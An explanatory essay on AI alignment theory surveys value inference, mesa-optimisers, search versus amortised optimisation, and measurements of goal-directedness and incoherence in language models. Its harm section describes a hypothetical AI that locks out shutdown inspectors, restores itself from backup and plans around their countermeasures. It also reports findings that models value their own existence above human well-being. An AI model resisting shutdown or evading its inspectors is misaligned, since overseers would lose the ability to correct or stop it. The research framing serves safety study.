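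Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's values, calls his work on this "concept extrapolation". AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes the aim as extending a concept sensibly when circumstances change, as physicists did with mass after special relativity. People extending "rights" or "consent" to a new technology have no equivalent of the experiments physicists used to test their new concept.

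One way to predict what a person values is to infer it from their other values. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more than they can show through their actions, but that their values depend on one another in rational ways. If a farmer values land because he needs quiet for his animals, an observer can predict that he will object to a plane flying over it at 50 metres but not to one at 10,000. The prediction will be wrong if he also cares about sovereignty over his land as a matter of principle, so the method depends on starting with the right reasons.

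A system can also ask people what they mean by a concept. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) begin *Alignment Games* with a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person pictures bold shapes and less text, but the AI system produces bright colours and cartoons. In their framework, the system shows which features it included under "appealing", and the person can add a missing feature or change the priorities instead of repeatedly correcting the poster. They illustrate the framework with examples from teaching, coding and writing.

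Asking people what they want works best when they already have a preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers ranked the same bets differently depending on how the question was put, and people's answers about an unprecedented technology may well vary in the same way. In response to problems like these, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI assistant follow standards for what a good assistant does, which the people affected would negotiate, instead of maximising anyone's preferences. The assistant would then depend less on inferring preferences, but "a good assistant" is another concept that someone will have to extend to new cases.

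### Whether training produces optimisers

The same two accounts are also competing predictions about AI systems. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser", is one that training has produced inside a network. They worried that its objective might differ from the one used in training.

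They expected training to favour such systems because a search procedure can be short. In the Tower of Hanoi, a table of best moves grows with every extra disc, whereas a search procedure stays the same length. If training favours short solutions and the tasks are varied enough, it should produce a general procedure rather than a collection of special cases.

Matthew Barnett objected that people wouldn't count as optimisers under this definition, because presumably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective that the rest tries to maximise. He also pointed out that the danger doesn't require search. For example, a small network trained to open chests with keys in mazes where keys are scarce may learn to go to the nearest key. In a maze full of keys, it would then keep collecting them long after it had enough, like a system built to maximise keys, though it neither searches nor represents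 an objective.

A reply to Barnett compares three prisoners. Alice spends every waking moment planning her escape. Carol never plans one, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. Bob's personality is closer to Carol's. But if the prison has five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, it has a 99.999% chance of holding Carol, while Bob will look for a way to make all five fail together. A system that explicitly optimises only a small part of the time can therefore be almost as dangerous as one that does nothing else.

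That seems right about the danger, but the definition still affects which remedy will work, because a researcher who looks inside the key collector's network for a harmful objective won't find one.

### Search by constraints and subproblems

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as search. Many people think it means generating complete plans and scoring each one, which would be far too slow for most real problems. John Wentworth argued in 2022 that neither people nor good search programs work that way. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a lack of free time, finds a gap in her calendar, and then picks a shop near where she will be.

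A shopper choosing among 40 possible times, five shops and four routes to each shop would need 800 evaluations to score every plan. If she can make the choices one after another, she needs at most 40 + 5 + 4 = 49 checks.

Wentworth calls the underlying ability general-purpose search. It takes any of a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves the goal or scores well on it. It can call itself to solve subproblems, as the recursive recipe does in the Tower of Hanoi. It can also produce its own rules of thumb by ignoring constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a useful rule of thumb in the real maze. Such rules depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time can start with their calendar whether they are planning a holiday or a dental appointment.

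He therefore expects training to produce a search process that one can point at different goals. One objection is that his definition is too broad, because it would include the school method for solving simultaneous equations, which computes the answer without considering alternatives. And people working on hard problems may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities and otherwise rely on abstractions and analogies.

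The process he describes combines the two accounts. It is close to means-ends analysis, may stop at the first plan that works, and depends on concepts such as "free afternoon" to divide up the problem. If he is right, advanced AI will be good at reaching whatever goal it is working on, but it won't necessarily have one fixed objective of its own.

### The case for amortised optimisation

In *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022), Millidge predicted that advanced AI would work less like search. He distinguishes direct optimisation, which works out the best response when a problem arrives, from amortised optimisation, which needs more computation in advance but very little per problem. That is why most machine learning is amortised.

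He thinks the difference matters for safety. With more computing power, a direct optimiser can search further and find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortised system tends to stay close to the behaviour in its training data, so developers can shape it through the data as well as the reward, and should see fewer sudden jumps in ability. He thinks people use both methods, mostly acting on learned responses but planning when a task is new and they care enough. He expected the first human-level AI systems to be similar, though he was very unsure.

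Some of his reasons have weakened since 2022. He thought a network with a fixed number of layers would struggle to learn powerful search, but researchers have since found limited look-ahead in networks trained on chess and Sokoban. He also regarded a language model's step-by-step reasoning as a basic form of direct optimisation. Models now reason at much greater length, and GPT-6 Astra did well on unfamiliar games by writing down their rules and planning with them. Evidently, a network that learned entirely from past solutions can plan for new situations.

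Another reply is that the method may not matter to whoever loses, such as a chess player beaten by Leela's network running without its separate search. Amortisation does change where a system is likely to fail. Leela's learned preference for safe play made it miss winning sacrifices, whereas a pure direct optimiser would have missed only what it lacked the time to search.

### Measuring goals and coherence in AI models

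Researchers are starting to replace some of this speculation with measurements. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues tested how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then checked whether it did as well on the whole task as those abilities allowed. Most models fell short. This comparison is useful because a model that fails a task may lack the ability or may not be fully using it, and its success rate alone is not enough to tell which is true.

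*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal activity. The behavioural tests compare an agent's actions with the best possible ones for a proposed goal, then alter the environment and add tasks with several goals to see whether the pattern holds. The combination partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder, because it gives the analyst two kinds of evidence that could conflict. But a probe can't show that the agent uses the information the probe detects.

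In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and checked whether a single utility function could account for each model's answers. The fit was better for more capable models. Some preferences were alarming, such as models valuing their own existence more than human well-being. But a good fit shows only that a model chooses as if it were maximising a utility function. It could answer consistently because it has learned consistent concepts of better and worse, without consulting a utility function.

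*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It divides a model's errors into bias, the same mistake every time, and variance, which differs between attempts, and calls variance's share of the error "incoherence". Models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned longer and took more actions. Larger models were often more incoherent than smaller ones, though the effect of capability depended on how hard the task was.

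Incoherence can rise even as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose two models are each meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. The older model is equally likely to bring it to 21 or 25 degrees, and the newer model is equally likely to bring it to 19 or 23.

| Model | Average temperature | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 23 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
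| Newer | 21 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The newer model is as erratic as the older one but less biased, so a larger share of its remaining error is random. The result about larger models is therefore compatible with their pursuing goals more reliably. The result about longer reasoning is harder to reconcile with the expectation that AI systems will fail by steadily carrying out the wrong plan.

These findings don't contradict Mazeika's, because answering short questions about outcomes is different from completing a long task. People can also describe their priorities consistently and then spend their time on other things.

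### How each kind of system could cause harm

If advanced AI is mainly an explicit optimiser, most of the risk lies in its objective. The system may give up anything the objective leaves out for a slightly better score, and more computing power lets it find more ways to do so. With the false reward for driving on ice, for example, a better planner would do more damage because it would find more ice to drive on.

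A system that acts mainly through concepts fails differently from one that optimises an objective, by applying a familiar response where it doesn't belong. Suppose a company's AI system has learned to treat unexpected access to its servers as an intrusion. When safety inspectors log in to shut it down, it classes them as intruders, locks them out and restores itself from a backup. It has resisted shutdown by applying its usual response to intruders, without comparing a future in which it survives with one in which it doesn't.

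Concepts can also supply the goals for a search. If the same system can plan, "keep intruders out" becomes a goal, and the system can look for ways round each new measure the inspectors take. There is a further danger if, as Barsalou's "ideals" suggest, the best members of a category are the most extreme ones. A system that looks for the best example of "safe" or "helpful" may then settle on something far from any case people had in mind when they taught it the word.

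Millidge divides the task of preventing this into three parts. A system has to learn human value concepts, training has to make it act on them, and the concepts have to withstand optimisation, whether by people or by the system's own search for actions it rates highly. He considers the first part the easiest, because models trained on human writing have already learned a lot about what people value. But learning a concept doesn't make a system act on it, and models also learn deception and revenge from the same writing.

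The type of failure affects which precautions work. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents, and redundancy is a standard defence against those. If three copies of a system each make a wrong decision 10% of the time, independently, a majority of them will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But redundancy won't help if all three have learned the same mistaken concept of an intruder, because they will all lock out the inspectors.
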